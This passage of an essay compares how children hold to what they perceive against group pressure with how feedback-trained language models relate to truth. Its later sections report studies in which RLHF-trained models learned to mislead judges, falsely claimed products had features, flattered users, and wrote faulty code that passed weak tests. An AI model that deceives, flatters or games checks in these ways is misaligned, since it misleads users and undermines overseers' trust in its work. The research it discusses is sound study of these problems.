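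P(wrong name) = (1 − θ) × (1 − q)

Here θ is the share of speakers of that kind who know the words, and q is the chance that a speaker who doesn't know them gets one right anyway. If q is 0.5, the probability of a wrong name is 5 per cent when θ is 0.9 and 40 per cent when θ is 0.2, so the same mistake is much more surprising from a speaker whom the infant expects to know the words. The full model fits where the infants looked, so expectations of this kind could explain their behaviour, though another explanation might fit as well.

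Some evidence suggests that even younger infants follow what another person takes a word to refer to. *Fourteen‐month‐old infants track the language comprehension of communicative partners* reports experiments on the N400, a brain response that typically follows a word that doesn't fit. The infants showed this response when a name did not match the object, and a very similar one when the name matched but an observer in the room must have believed that a different object was there. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the infants were tracking the difference between the object and someone else's belief about it. The researchers describe the evidence as indirect, and a brain response at 14 months is very different from judging that somebody is wrong.

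Two-year-olds can say when a statement is false. Pea (1982), in *Origins of verbal logic*, found that children aged two to three corrected false statements and agreed with true ones unprompted. According to Corriveau and Harris, children of 30 and 36 months often answered "No" when they heard "That's a cat" about a dog, but rarely did when the name was right. In *Right and righteous* (2013), a study that included 104 children aged two to five, even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. Among the older children, the ability to call such statements "truth" and "lie" developed along with approval of the true ones and disapproval of the false ones.

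A two-year-old who answers "No" is already challenging a claim that seems wrong, which is one of the things Brandom expects of people who make claims. This challenge is easy, though, because the child knows the word "dog" well, the dog is in plain view, and only one adult has said something odd about it.

### Choosing whom to learn from

Children also use people's mistakes about familiar things to decide whom to believe about unfamiliar ones. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. The children could then learn names for new objects from the same two people. Those who could consistently say which person had been reliable, or unreliable, trusted the reliable one, while the others showed no preference.

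A child can't check the name of a new object by looking at it, so the child in this experiment has to take somebody's word. But the child chooses whose word to take by comparing what each person said earlier with the balls and shoes they were naming. Similarly, if the girl in the garden had often heard her father call foxes dogs in broad daylight, she would have reason to trust him less at dusk.

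Children may simply prefer pleasant people, and someone who calls a ball a shoe may seem strange. In 2020 Tong, Wang and Danovitch pooled the results of 88 experiments with children aged three to six. The children tended to trust knowledgeable people, but also people with positive social traits, such as being nice. When a knowledgeable person had negative traits and an ignorant one had positive traits, four- to six-year-olds favored the knowledgeable person, while three-year-olds showed no clear preference. So by about four, children can treat being likeable and being right as different reasons for listening to someone.

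The number of people who agree also affects what children accept. In the experiments in *Going With the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009), several adults indicated which object an unfamiliar word referred to, and all but one chose the same object. Three- and four-year-olds sided with the majority, and afterwards preferred to learn from one of its members rather than the dissenter.

Children are right to follow the majority on names, because what most speakers call an object is good evidence of its name. A majority deserves less weight on other subjects. *Children's Use of Majority Information Is Influenced by Pragmatic Inferences* (Pham and Buchsbaum, 2019) tested 250 four- and five-year-olds and found that a majority's influence depended on whether the children were learning names or learning about causes, and on what the majority's testimony implied. To find out whether children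 follow what they see or what other people say when the two conflict, psychologists therefore need a question whose answer doesn't depend on what people agree on, such as the length of a line.

### Agreeing aloud with a wrong majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked adults to compare the lengths of lines after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. The adults went along with the group about a third of the time.

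Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, adapted the method for four-year-olds at German kindergartens. Four children who knew one another sat in separate booths, each with a picture book. The left-hand page showed a family of animals: a large father, a middle-sized mother and a small baby. The right-hand page showed one of the three again, and each child in turn said which it was. One child always answered last, and in 12 of the 18 spoken rounds this child's book showed a different-sized animal from the other three books. The other children were describing their own pages correctly, but the last child heard all three give what seemed to be the same wrong answer.

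When the books matched, the 24 children who answered last were right 97 per cent of the time. When the books differed, they agreed with the group in 37.5 per cent of rounds, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once. They also took longer to answer. The experimenter gave only neutral responses, so the children who agreed with the group got no reward for it in the session.

A second experiment, with 18 new groups, tested whether the children had changed their minds. A lamp in the booth showed whether to answer aloud or to point silently to the matching animal. Only the experimenter could see the child point. After hearing the same wrong answers, the last child agreed with the group in 31.5 per cent of rounds when answering aloud and in 9.3 per cent when pointing. Haun and Tomasello conclude that the children mostly kept their own judgement and changed only what they said in front of the others.

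However, the two kinds of answer differed in more than privacy, because only the spoken one used a word. A child might have decided from the others' answers that "Papa" was the word for an animal of this size, and so have said it sincerely while pointing to the animal that matched in size. Corriveau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Young Children's Deference to a Consensus Varies by Culture and Judgment Setting*, avoided this problem by having every child point. Their 94 children, aged three to five, watched videos in which three men or three boys all pointed to the wrong line as "the big one". Half of the children then answered in front of the experimenter, and half while she hid behind a screen. About 38 per cent of the children were right on all four trials with the men when the experimenter could see them, compared with 62 per cent when she couldn't.

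Nearly all of this difference came from one group. American-born children of Asian immigrants chose the right line on an average of 4.5 trials out of 8 in public and 6.6 in private. White American children scored about 7.3 in both settings, and the scores of Asian American children whose parents were also born in the United States differed only slightly between the two. Children's upbringing therefore seems to affect how strongly they want to be seen to agree, but in private the three groups judged the lines about equally well.

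Corriveau and colleagues think the children who gave way were showing "respectful deference", meaning that they took seriously the possibility that the group was right, and weren't simply hiding what they knew. Children in the public setting were less critical of the men and boys in the videos, and more often misremembered which line the group had chosen.

The children's mistakes in memory suggest that agreement had not begun to change what they believed about the lines. In the first of Corriveau and Harris's two experiments, eight children misremembered which line the adults had picked, and all eight said it was the longest one. This mistake made the adults look more accurate than they were, but a child could make it only by knowing which line was the longest.

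### The children who built a bridge

Corriveau and Harris wanted to know whether children who went along with others' wrong answer would also act on it. In their first experiment, 40 three- and four-year-olds in Massachusetts saw three black strips of board, two of them 10 and 20 per cent shorter than the longest. All the children could pick out "the big one" when they judged for themselves. They then watched three women on video point to one of the shorter strips. The three-year-olds followed the women on 21 per cent of trials and the four-year-olds on 19 per cent. No child chose the other short strip, so these were not careless mistakes.

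In the second experiment, with 40 children in Buffalo, New York, the experimenter added a practical task after each question about the lines. A toy rabbit stood on one side of a gap, and the sticker that the child liked better lay on the other. A strip long enough to span the gap would make a bridge, and the rabbit could then give the child the sticker. Only the longest strip would reach. With strips of 30, 27 and 24 centimetres, for example, the gap was 29.5 centimetres wide.

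The children followed the women on 41 of the 160 questions about the lines, and 22 of the 40 children did so at least once. Yet they chose the longest strip on all 160 bridge trials.

| Study | Situation | Wrong answers | Comparison | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Haun and Tomasello, second experiment | Answering aloud | 35% | Pointing, unseen by the other children | 14% |
| Corriveau and colleagues | Experimenter watching | 30% | Experimenter behind a screen | 16% |
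| Corriveau and Harris, second experiment | Judging the strips | 26% | Choosing a strip for the bridge | 0% |

This is the most direct evidence about practical success, because a 27-centimetre strip won't span a 29.5-centimetre gap however many adults prefer it. Like the imagined child who calls a fox "dog" to please a caregiver but keeps away from it, the children sometimes gave the women's answer but acted on the length of the strips. Success semantics holds that what would make an action succeed fixes the content of the belief behind it. If that is right, these beliefs were about length, not about what the women had endorsed.

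The result also concerns the word "big". The experimenter asked for "the big one" in both tasks, first as a question about the strips and then "to help make the bridge". The children applied the word to the longest strip when they needed one for the bridge. A child who had come to use "big" for whatever adults point to would have chosen the women's strip both times.

The children tried out their bridges only after answering all the questions, so the experiment does not show that practical failure corrected anyone. They could see which strip was longer and used what they saw when they wanted the sticker. This supports the perceptual part of the asymmetry view better than it supports the claim that success and failure train children's words.

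The change may have another explanation. The bridge question always came second, and children often change an answer when an adult asks again. Bonawitz et al. (2020) suggest that children may be reasoning about why the adult is asking, and taking the question as a reason to reconsider. This could explain why some children abandoned the women's strip, but not why the children who were right the first time kept their answer.

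A more serious limitation is that the women never said which strip would make a good bridge, so a child could defer to them about the lines without contradicting them about the bridge. If the women had recommended the 27-centimetre strip for crossing the gap, some children might have tried it. The sample is also small. Even if one in ten children who defer would build with the wrong strip, there is about a 10 per cent chance that none of the 22 would do so.

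### When children believe what they are told

In all these experiments, the child could look at the picture or the lines while answering. Children defer to others more when they have to answer from memory.

In a 2004 experiment by Clément et al., three- and four-year-olds looked at an object and noted its colour before it went into a box. Two people then looked into the box and each gave a wrong colour. One had described things correctly until then, and the other had not. Most children answered with the colour they had seen. Corriveau and Harris report that 11 per cent of the three-year-olds and 22 per cent of the four-year-olds agreed with the person who had been reliable. Hardly any agreed with the unreliable one.

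Other studies found that children trusted adults much more. Jaswal (2010) reported that 30-month-olds repeatedly believed an adult who contradicted what they had just seen, even when they had an incentive to ignore the adult. They were more sceptical if they could see at the time that the adult was wrong, or if they had already gathered evidence for their own belief. In Ma and Ganea (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy in one place and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen the toy go, but most three-year-olds looked where the adult said it was.

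These results are harder for the asymmetry view to explain than the results about lines. In the bridge task, children who wanted something went back to relying on what they could see, but here many of the three-year-olds who wanted to find the toy acted on a false statement and went to the wrong place. The topic of the statement may explain part of the difference. A hidden toy can move without a child noticing, but an object in a box seldom changes colour, so a child has more reason to update a belief about a toy's location than one about an object's colour.

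Experience can quickly reduce this trust. In Ma and Ganea's study, three-year-olds went back to relying on what they had seen after finding the toy that way once, or after experiencing the adult being wrong once, so practical success can correct a child's reliance on other people's words. But *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of how children aged two to five understand falsity, cites experiments in which three-year-olds kept trusting, for as many as ten trials, someone who was deliberately misleading them. Even when asked only to repeat what a speaker said, three-year-olds tend to report false statements as if they had been true. According to the same study, children become good at interpreting, remembering and rejecting false statements at around four or five.

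Children also defer to adults when what they see is hard to classify. In experiments that Corriveau and Harris describe, Jaswal and Markman showed two-year-olds a picture of a creature that looked mostly like a fish but had some features of a bird. Left to themselves, the children said it lived in the water, but if an adult called it a bird, they said it lived in a nest. Two-year-olds with larger vocabularies changed their answers the most, so ignorance of the words doesn't explain this. In another study of such mixed creatures, 95 per cent of preschoolers accepted at least one unexpected name from their mothers, although a stranger had given a name that fitted the creature's appearance better.

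A fox at dusk is rather like these pictures. If the girl can't see the animal well, she can reasonably accept her father's word that it is a dog, since he knows more about animals than she does. She might then expect it to bark or to go home with the neighbour. Her belief about this animal would come from her father, but "dog" would keep its usual meaning, because she would expect the animal to behave as dogs do.

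Corriveau and Harris also mention an unpublished study from 2006 that bears on approval more directly. The psychologist Maria Fusaro had an experimenter tell three- and four-year-olds plausible claims and implausible ones, such as that fish live in trees. A bystander silently showed approval or disapproval. Most of the children rejected the implausible claims, but 37 per cent accepted them when the bystander approved. Approval can therefore influence what some young children say they believe, even about a subject they know something about. However, the bystander was approving of an adult's statement, not of anything the child had said.

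### Germs and the shape of the earth

According to Pasquini et al. (2007), children have to learn from other people about things such as germs, the shape of the earth and the role of the brain in thinking. In a 2006 study by Harris and colleagues, young children were confident that germs exist, although they had never seen one. They seem to accept such things much as adults accept what chemists say about uranium.

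Holding to what one sees does not always lead to the truth. The ground looks flat, and a child who trusted only perception would go on believing that the earth is flat, so here the child does better to believe other people. Deference can look like a weakness in the studies of lines and hidden toys because the experimenters arranged for the other people to be wrong. Outside the laboratory, adults are usually right about what they tell children, and a child who ignored them would learn much less.

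A child who has to rely on others about germs can still understand that they might be mistaken. The child would need a microscope or a better-informed adult to detect a mistake, but can understand that one is possible just by applying an idea learned from easier cases. A four-year-old who has watched three women choose the wrong strip knows that several adults can agree and be wrong. That idea isn't limited to things the child can see, though the experiments with lines don't test whether four-year-olds extend it to germs.

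The evidence therefore suggests that the age at which children hold to what they see depends on the subject. By two or three, they reject wrong names for familiar things in front of them. At three and four, most can judge an obvious length correctly after a group has got it wrong, and they rely on that judgement when they have a practical use for it. Until about four, many can't resist an adult's false claim about where a toy is, even when they saw someone hide it. Children haven't observed germs or the brain for themselves, so the most they can do is choose carefully whom to believe about them.

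### Children who already have words

A defender of the parity view can object that all these children already understood some words. A child can notice that the women in the video have misapplied "big" only if the word already means something to the child, and the experiments don't show how the child learned that meaning. Perhaps the child learned it through approval at 18 months and, at four, uses it to judge that other people have misused the word. If so, the bridge task measures children's independence after they have learned the word through approval.

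This objection is right about a limit of these experiments, which cannot test whether infants resist wrong names before they know any names. A name can seem wrong only to someone who has some idea of the right one. Even the 16-month-olds who stared at the speaker knew the word for a shoe.

The experiments do bear on what keeps children using a word for the right things after they have learned it. If approval still controlled how children used "dog", a two-year-old who heard an adult call a dog a cat would have no reason to say "No". So approval may have helped to teach the word, but by two or three the child can keep using it correctly when a particular adult disagrees. A critic of preference training who faces the defensive form of the tu quoque reply has to name a difference between the girl and a model, and could name this ability. The critic would then have to say at what age children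 acquire it and accept that it is much weaker for things they can't see.

Davidson suggests another answer, that the idea of error comes from talking with other people. If he was right, it is no surprise that the children who hold to what they see in these studies can already talk. The improvement between three and five fits this, because five-year-olds have had more conversations in which someone turned out to be wrong. But better memory and self-control, developing for other reasons, could also explain the improvement. If the researchers are right about the brain responses of 14-month-olds, some sense of another person's mistaken belief appears earlier than Davidson's account allows.

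Neither answer establishes that a first word gets its meaning from perception rather than approval. An experiment could come closer by teaching toddlers a new word for objects with a visible feature, such as a handle. An adult would approve of the word for most of the objects with handles, but also for a few without. If the toddlers then used the word only for new objects with handles, they would be following the feature despite some of the approval. If they also accepted the word for objects like the exceptions, the result would be harder to interpret, because the approval might have misled them about handles or correctly taught them that the word had a wider meaning. To tell which had happened, the experimenter would have to give the toddlers a task that required a handle and ask for the right object by its new name.

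## What feedback-trained models have besides approval

A four-year-old who watches three women choose the wrong strip of board as the longest can still see which strip is longest. A critic of preference training thinks a language model has no comparable check, because only other people's verdicts tie its words to the facts. That criticism would matter little in practice if ratings were almost always accurate, and it would be false if the model had another source of correction.

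### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on whether ratings diverge from truth. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Wen and colleagues trained both with rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then paid people to judge work the models produced before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

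Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the questions, depending on the reward model. Accuracy hardly changed. The judges also became worse at spotting mistakes, accepting 29.6 per cent of the wrong programs before the training and 47.9 per cent afterwards.

Faults in the set-up may explain much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward model for the questions never received the passage, so it could only favour arguments that sounded right. The model in training received a passage cut so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and trained a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.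 With the cuts restored, the newer model did little better than guessing. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human judges, and still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

Without the passage, a reward model can judge an answer only by how sure it sounds, like a father judging whether his daughter is right about an animal he can't see. Once the reward model had the passage, training made the answers more accurate, so how far approval departs from truth depends partly on what the judge can check.

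Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case in which the customer can't check. A customer asks a shopping assistant for a product with some feature, such as a television with an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of the products' features, which the customer can't see. A larger language model played the customer and rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. To measure how useful the advice really was, Liang and colleagues scored each purchase:

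- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature
- (lowest price of a suitable product) / (price paid), if the product has the feature

A customer who pays $1,000 when another suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero.

*Machine Bullshit* measured what assistants trained in this way told customers. When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, the share of one model's answers claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8 per cent before the training to 67.9 per cent afterwards. When the table didn't mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The model's claims also diverged from the probabilities it gave to the same facts in multiple-choice questions, so confusion about the products doesn't fully explain the change.

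The critic predicted this divergence, though it appeared in small, older models with a simulated customer. But it counts against the idea that approval was the model's only source of information. The model had read the table, and training for approval changed what it said about the products more than the information it had about them. The children in the bridge experiment did something similar when they gave the women's answer and then built with the longest strip.

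Liang and colleagues also tried delaying the rating until the customer had learned how the purchase turned out, and satisfaction and usefulness both rose. This makes practical success part of the training, although the success is the customer's and not the model's. The success of the traveller who needed an embassy in Poland could help give a model's words content only if it affected what the model learned, which delayed ratings would allow. In the experiment, however, a language model simulated both the customer and the outcomes.

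OpenAI had trouble with immediate user ratings in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that flattered users, validated their doubts, and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

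### How often ratings favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can have a large effect on a model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of preference training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The score comes from the reward model, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time before training, agreeing scores one point more than correcting the mistake, and β is 2. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to about 65 per cent. If correcting the mistake scored one point more instead, the rate would fall to about 3 per cent.

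Shapira and colleagues tested which answers publicly available reward models score higher: those that agree with a user's mistake or those that correct it. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", then generated and scored 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

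The bias could arise because raters share the user's mistake, or because they like an answer that supports the user even when they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers.

Human raters seem to favour agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human ratings. In one collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was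 right.

For mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So the relation between approval and truth varies among raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even raters who rightly reward agreement with true claims may teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

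Some training replaces the human rater with a language model that follows written criteria, and these criteria can favour agreement more openly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for rewarding "social harmony", which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on such criteria for 20 values they expected to encourage agreement. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests on average, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values.

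The critic is therefore right that approval and truth diverge in training, and that training can widen the gap. But for most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the reward models didn't give the mistake a higher score. How much the gap matters also depends on what the model learned before anyone rated its answers.

### Text written by people who perceive

In the example with β, the effect of the bias depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before feedback training. If it had agreed only once in a thousand answers, the same training would raise the rate of agreement to about 0.7 per cent instead of 65 per cent. Shapira and colleagues note that there is almost nothing for the bias to amplify when a model is confident in its answer whatever the user believes. Pretraining can therefore give a model some of the resistance that a two-year-old shows by answering "No" when an adult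 calls a dog a cat.

Unlike the toddler, the model gets its confidence from what people have written about dogs, not from dogs themselves. But that writing doesn't depend on the raters. If a rater thinks foxes are a kind of cat, there are still thousands of pages by people who have kept, hunted or studied foxes. Those pages give the model information about foxes that doesn't depend on the rater's beliefs, although it does depend on the beliefs of the people who wrote them.

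It is harder to settle whether a model trained on such text represents foxes or only the ways people write about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière take their best evidence from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Researchers trained a model only to predict the next move in written records of games. It developed internal states that encoded whether each square was empty, held a disc belonging to the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. When the researchers changed one of these states, as if flipping a disc, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training kept these states because tracking the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves.

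Ordinary writing follows the world only loosely, unlike game records, which follow the board exactly. Williams points out that people often talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so a word can occur many times when the thing it names isn't nearby. He also discusses a finding that, in some models trained on text, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity, and the arrangement of these patterns partly matches that of the colours themselves. The models may therefore represent colours, but if the way people write about colours also has that arrangement, a model that represented only the writing would show the same match. Williams thinks the match could make the patterns be about colours only if it helps explain why the model succeeds at some task.

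Like text-only models, children learn words such as "Caesar" from talk about absent things. But children can learn other words with the thing in view, because adults often name what a child is looking at, whereas text-only training never pairs a word with the thing it names.

### Images as a source of information

Photographs could show a model the things themselves. Suppose someone mistakes a fox for a dog, photographs it and captions the picture "my neighbour's dog". The caption is wrong, but the picture still shows a fox. A model that learns from many such pictures gets information about foxes that no one's belief has altered, even though people chose what to photograph. The critic's premise that facts reach the model only through people's beliefs is therefore false of this model.

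Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless doubt that images alone do much to connect a model's words with things. Their example is CLIP, which learned to match photographs with their captions by much the same method as the network trained on the child's head-camera video. Only correct matches count as success in this training, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious pressure on the model to track anything about dogs beyond what the matching requires.

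This seems a little harsh compared with their treatment of Othello. If predicting moves can select states for tracking the board, matching captions might select states for tracking what is in the picture, since the caption usually names it. The rules of Othello tie the record of moves to the board more tightly than a caption is tied to a scene, but that is a difference of degree.

Critics have a stronger point about systems that add image input to a finished language model. In Flamingo, for example, developers leave the language model's weights unchanged and train only a connection from a component that processes images. Such a system can correctly describe a photograph of a dog, but its language model acquired its states for "dog" from text, and pictures played no part in selecting them.

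A child can also see a dog before it learns the word, and it acts on what it sees. It crawls after the dog and finds out whether the dog stays to be stroked. Its success depends partly on having seen correctly. A collection of captioned photographs doesn't provide this history of acting and finding out what happens.

### Rewards from a proof checker

In some training, developers reward a model's answers without asking anyone's opinion of them. For example, they can reward a model when its mathematical proof passes a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. They can also reward it when its code passes unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

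The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A rater who tries only the first ten values will see only primes, and could reasonably prefer an answer that argues fluently that the formula always gives primes. A sound checker will reject every supposed proof of that claim, however fluent, and will accept a one-line refutation that uses n = 40.

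The checker's reward doesn't depend on what a rater believes, whereas the facts about the formula could affect a rating only through the rater's belief. Lang and Forré use a proof to illustrate the limits of human feedback, because the person judging it may not be able to tell whether it is correct. The checker doesn't need that person's judgement, so the argument that training selects for agreement with raters doesn't apply to this part of a model's training.

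A reward that a program computes can still fail to track the truth if the program checks the wrong thing. A test that tried only n = 0 to 9 would make the same mistake as the rater. Wen and colleagues based their reward for programs on the two simplest of each problem's tests, because their judges had also relied on a few simple ones. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests. When they rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. Shapira and colleagues would call the weak test a failure of specification. People also have to write the statement that the model must prove, and a proof checker can't detect that they meant something else.

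These rewards can extend beyond mathematics and code only where something other than an opinion determines the result. A program could score a forecast of tomorrow's temperature against a thermometer, and the reward would then depend on the weather. But a program that checks the answer "Warsaw" against a stored list of capitals only applies the beliefs of whoever wrote the list. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków after the list was written, the program would still reward "Warsaw".

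Training a model with a checker to give only sound arguments in mathematics might also indirectly make it more careful elsewhere. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping conversations, yet those trained with delayed ratings did better on general tests of truthfulness, and those trained with immediate ratings did worse than before. A habit of accuracy could therefore plausibly carry over from proofs to statements about foxes. But that carryover wouldn't show that the proofs had connected the word "fox" with foxes, because the checker contains no information about them.

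Children get a few verdicts of this kind too, for example when they share out sweets, but hardly any of their first words are about arithmetic. A checker works best on subjects such as prime numbers, where a child usually has to trust a teacher. It is no help with subjects such as dogs and milk, which a child can learn about without a teacher.

### Robots that see, move and fail

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a body is enough to connect a language model's words with things, even though whether a robot grasps a cup doesn't depend on anyone's approval. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, shows why. Its language model split an instruction into simple actions, and a separate controller carried them out. If the robot dropped the cup, nothing in the language model changed, so its words had the same history they would have had without the robot.

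Developers of later systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA trained a language model further to control a robot. In their 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière pick out Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as the most interesting recent cases. These models learn from images, language, records of movement, and signals about the position of the robot's body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps at least some of the models' internal states because those states help the system choose actions that bring about the intended result. This comes close to the selected function that Dretske and Papineau described for an animal that reaches for something and gets it.

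How close it comes depends on what the training counts as success. If a model learns from recordings of a person guiding the robot's arm to the cup, and is rewarded for reproducing the recorded movement, success means matching what the person did. The movement carries information about cups, because the person did pick up the cup, but the model has learned by imitation. If the robot instead tries for itself, and the training favours whatever got the cup off the table, success depends on what happens to the cup.

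A robot's training can also depend on approval when a human judges the results, as happened when people rewarded the simulated robot hand for appearing to grasp the ball. A reward based on a pressure sensor in the fingers would have been harder to earn without actually grasping it. So robots have the advantage of learning from practical success only if the outcome itself affects the reward.

Even then, the outcome corrects only some mistakes. Suppose the people who label the training data call bowls "cups". A robot told to fetch a cup will learn to fetch a bowl. It can learn how to grip the bowl by lifting it, but it can learn only from people that English speakers call it something else. Children likewise have to learn from other people which animals are called "dogs" and which are called "wolves".

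A robot that fetches things on request mainly turns words into movements, so its training tests whether it responds correctly to "cup", not whether it says "cup" truthfully. The bridge experiment tested children the same way, with requests for "the big one". If the robot's model also talks, it could still call a bowl a cup to get its owner's approval while handling it as a bowl.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead a model to track features of the world that matter for its rewards without dividing things up as people do. A robot that only lifted cups by their handles might have a state for handles where a person would have one for cups. Varied tasks would help it tell the two apart, as they help a child tell "dog" from "friendly animal".

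### Words that came before the checks

Robot models of this kind usually start from a model that has already learned most of its words from text or captioned pictures. The model can write about cups long before the robot lifts one. A critic can argue that sight and movement come too late to give these words their meaning and only attach skills to them.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the order need not matter. They imagine an untrained model that by chance has the same weights as a trained one. Its states would have no functions at first, but they say that even a little further training would begin to give them some. If so, learning to fetch cups can give a new function to a state that first served to predict the word "cup". Their reply to Grindrod, that even a small adjustment can add a new standard of success, also applies here.

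This works only for the words that the further training uses. Fetching cups gives the model no new standard of success for "fox" or "democracy", unless the states behind those words are connected with the ones that training has changed. The robot must also use the same internal state to handle cups as to talk about them. Researchers could test this much as they did with Othello, by altering the state for "cup" and checking whether the robot's grasp and its description of the table both change. If only the grasp changed, the robot would have one state for handling cups and another for talking about them.

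The same question arises about children, who presumably understand "germ" and "Caesar" through other words, learned in the presence of the things they name. A defender of the parity view can say the same of a robot model. If its words for shapes, positions and household objects have a history of success, its word for Caesar may rely on those words, as the child's does.

The child, however, first learned words that experience tested and learned the others partly through them, whereas the model learned all its words together from text before experience tested a few. Whether this difference matters depends on the theory. For Davidson, it would matter whether the model's use of "Caesar" traces back to occasions when it and a person responded to the same thing, and the use of a word learned earlier from text doesn't. For a theory of selected function, it matters whether the connections between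 the words now help the model succeed. Neither answer is obviously right, and the same difficulty arises on a small scale for an adult who reads about snow for years before seeing any.

Many chatbots can also check things as they answer, without further training. They can search for a page, or run a program and read the error message. The result can overturn the chatbot's first answer, just as walking closer to the hedge could overturn what the girl first said. But the search returns more text, and neither result changes the model's weights unless developers later train on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model or the whole system of model, memory and tools represents the world in such a case, and leave the question open.

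### Which comparison fits which system

The comparison with children therefore has to say which kind of model it is about.

| System | What informs it independently of raters | What success in training depends on | Closest case in childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, with preference training | Other people's writing | What raters prefer | Learning about Caesar from a teacher |
| The same, with checked rewards | Writing and the checker's results | Also whether a proof or program passes | The same, plus sharing out sweets |
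| Model that perceives and acts, trained on outcomes | Also images and the results of its movements | Also whether an action achieves its goal | Reaching for a dog that somebody has named |

For a text-only model with preference training, the comparison with children holds for some words but not for the whole vocabulary. A child depends on other people for "germ" much as the model does, and both learn from what people say as well as from their approval. But the model also depends on people in this way for "milk", which the child does not. The evidence that ratings can reward agreement with mistakes applies most strongly to this kind of system, because only other people's writing can counter a mistaken rating.

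Rewards from a checker change the comparison between models and children only for the subjects the checker covers. A model trained this way is held to a firmer standard than most children are on whether a formula always yields primes, but the comparison is unchanged for its words for animals and food.

A model that learns from the results of its own actions has the kind of check that the asymmetry view reserves for children, at least for the objects it handles and the words in its instructions. A critic who relies on perception and practical success can't deny this merely because the system is a machine or because people also rated its answers. The critic can still ask how many of the model's words those actions have tested. A robot trained to clear tables might have tested a few hundred words for household things and learned the rest of its vocabulary from text.
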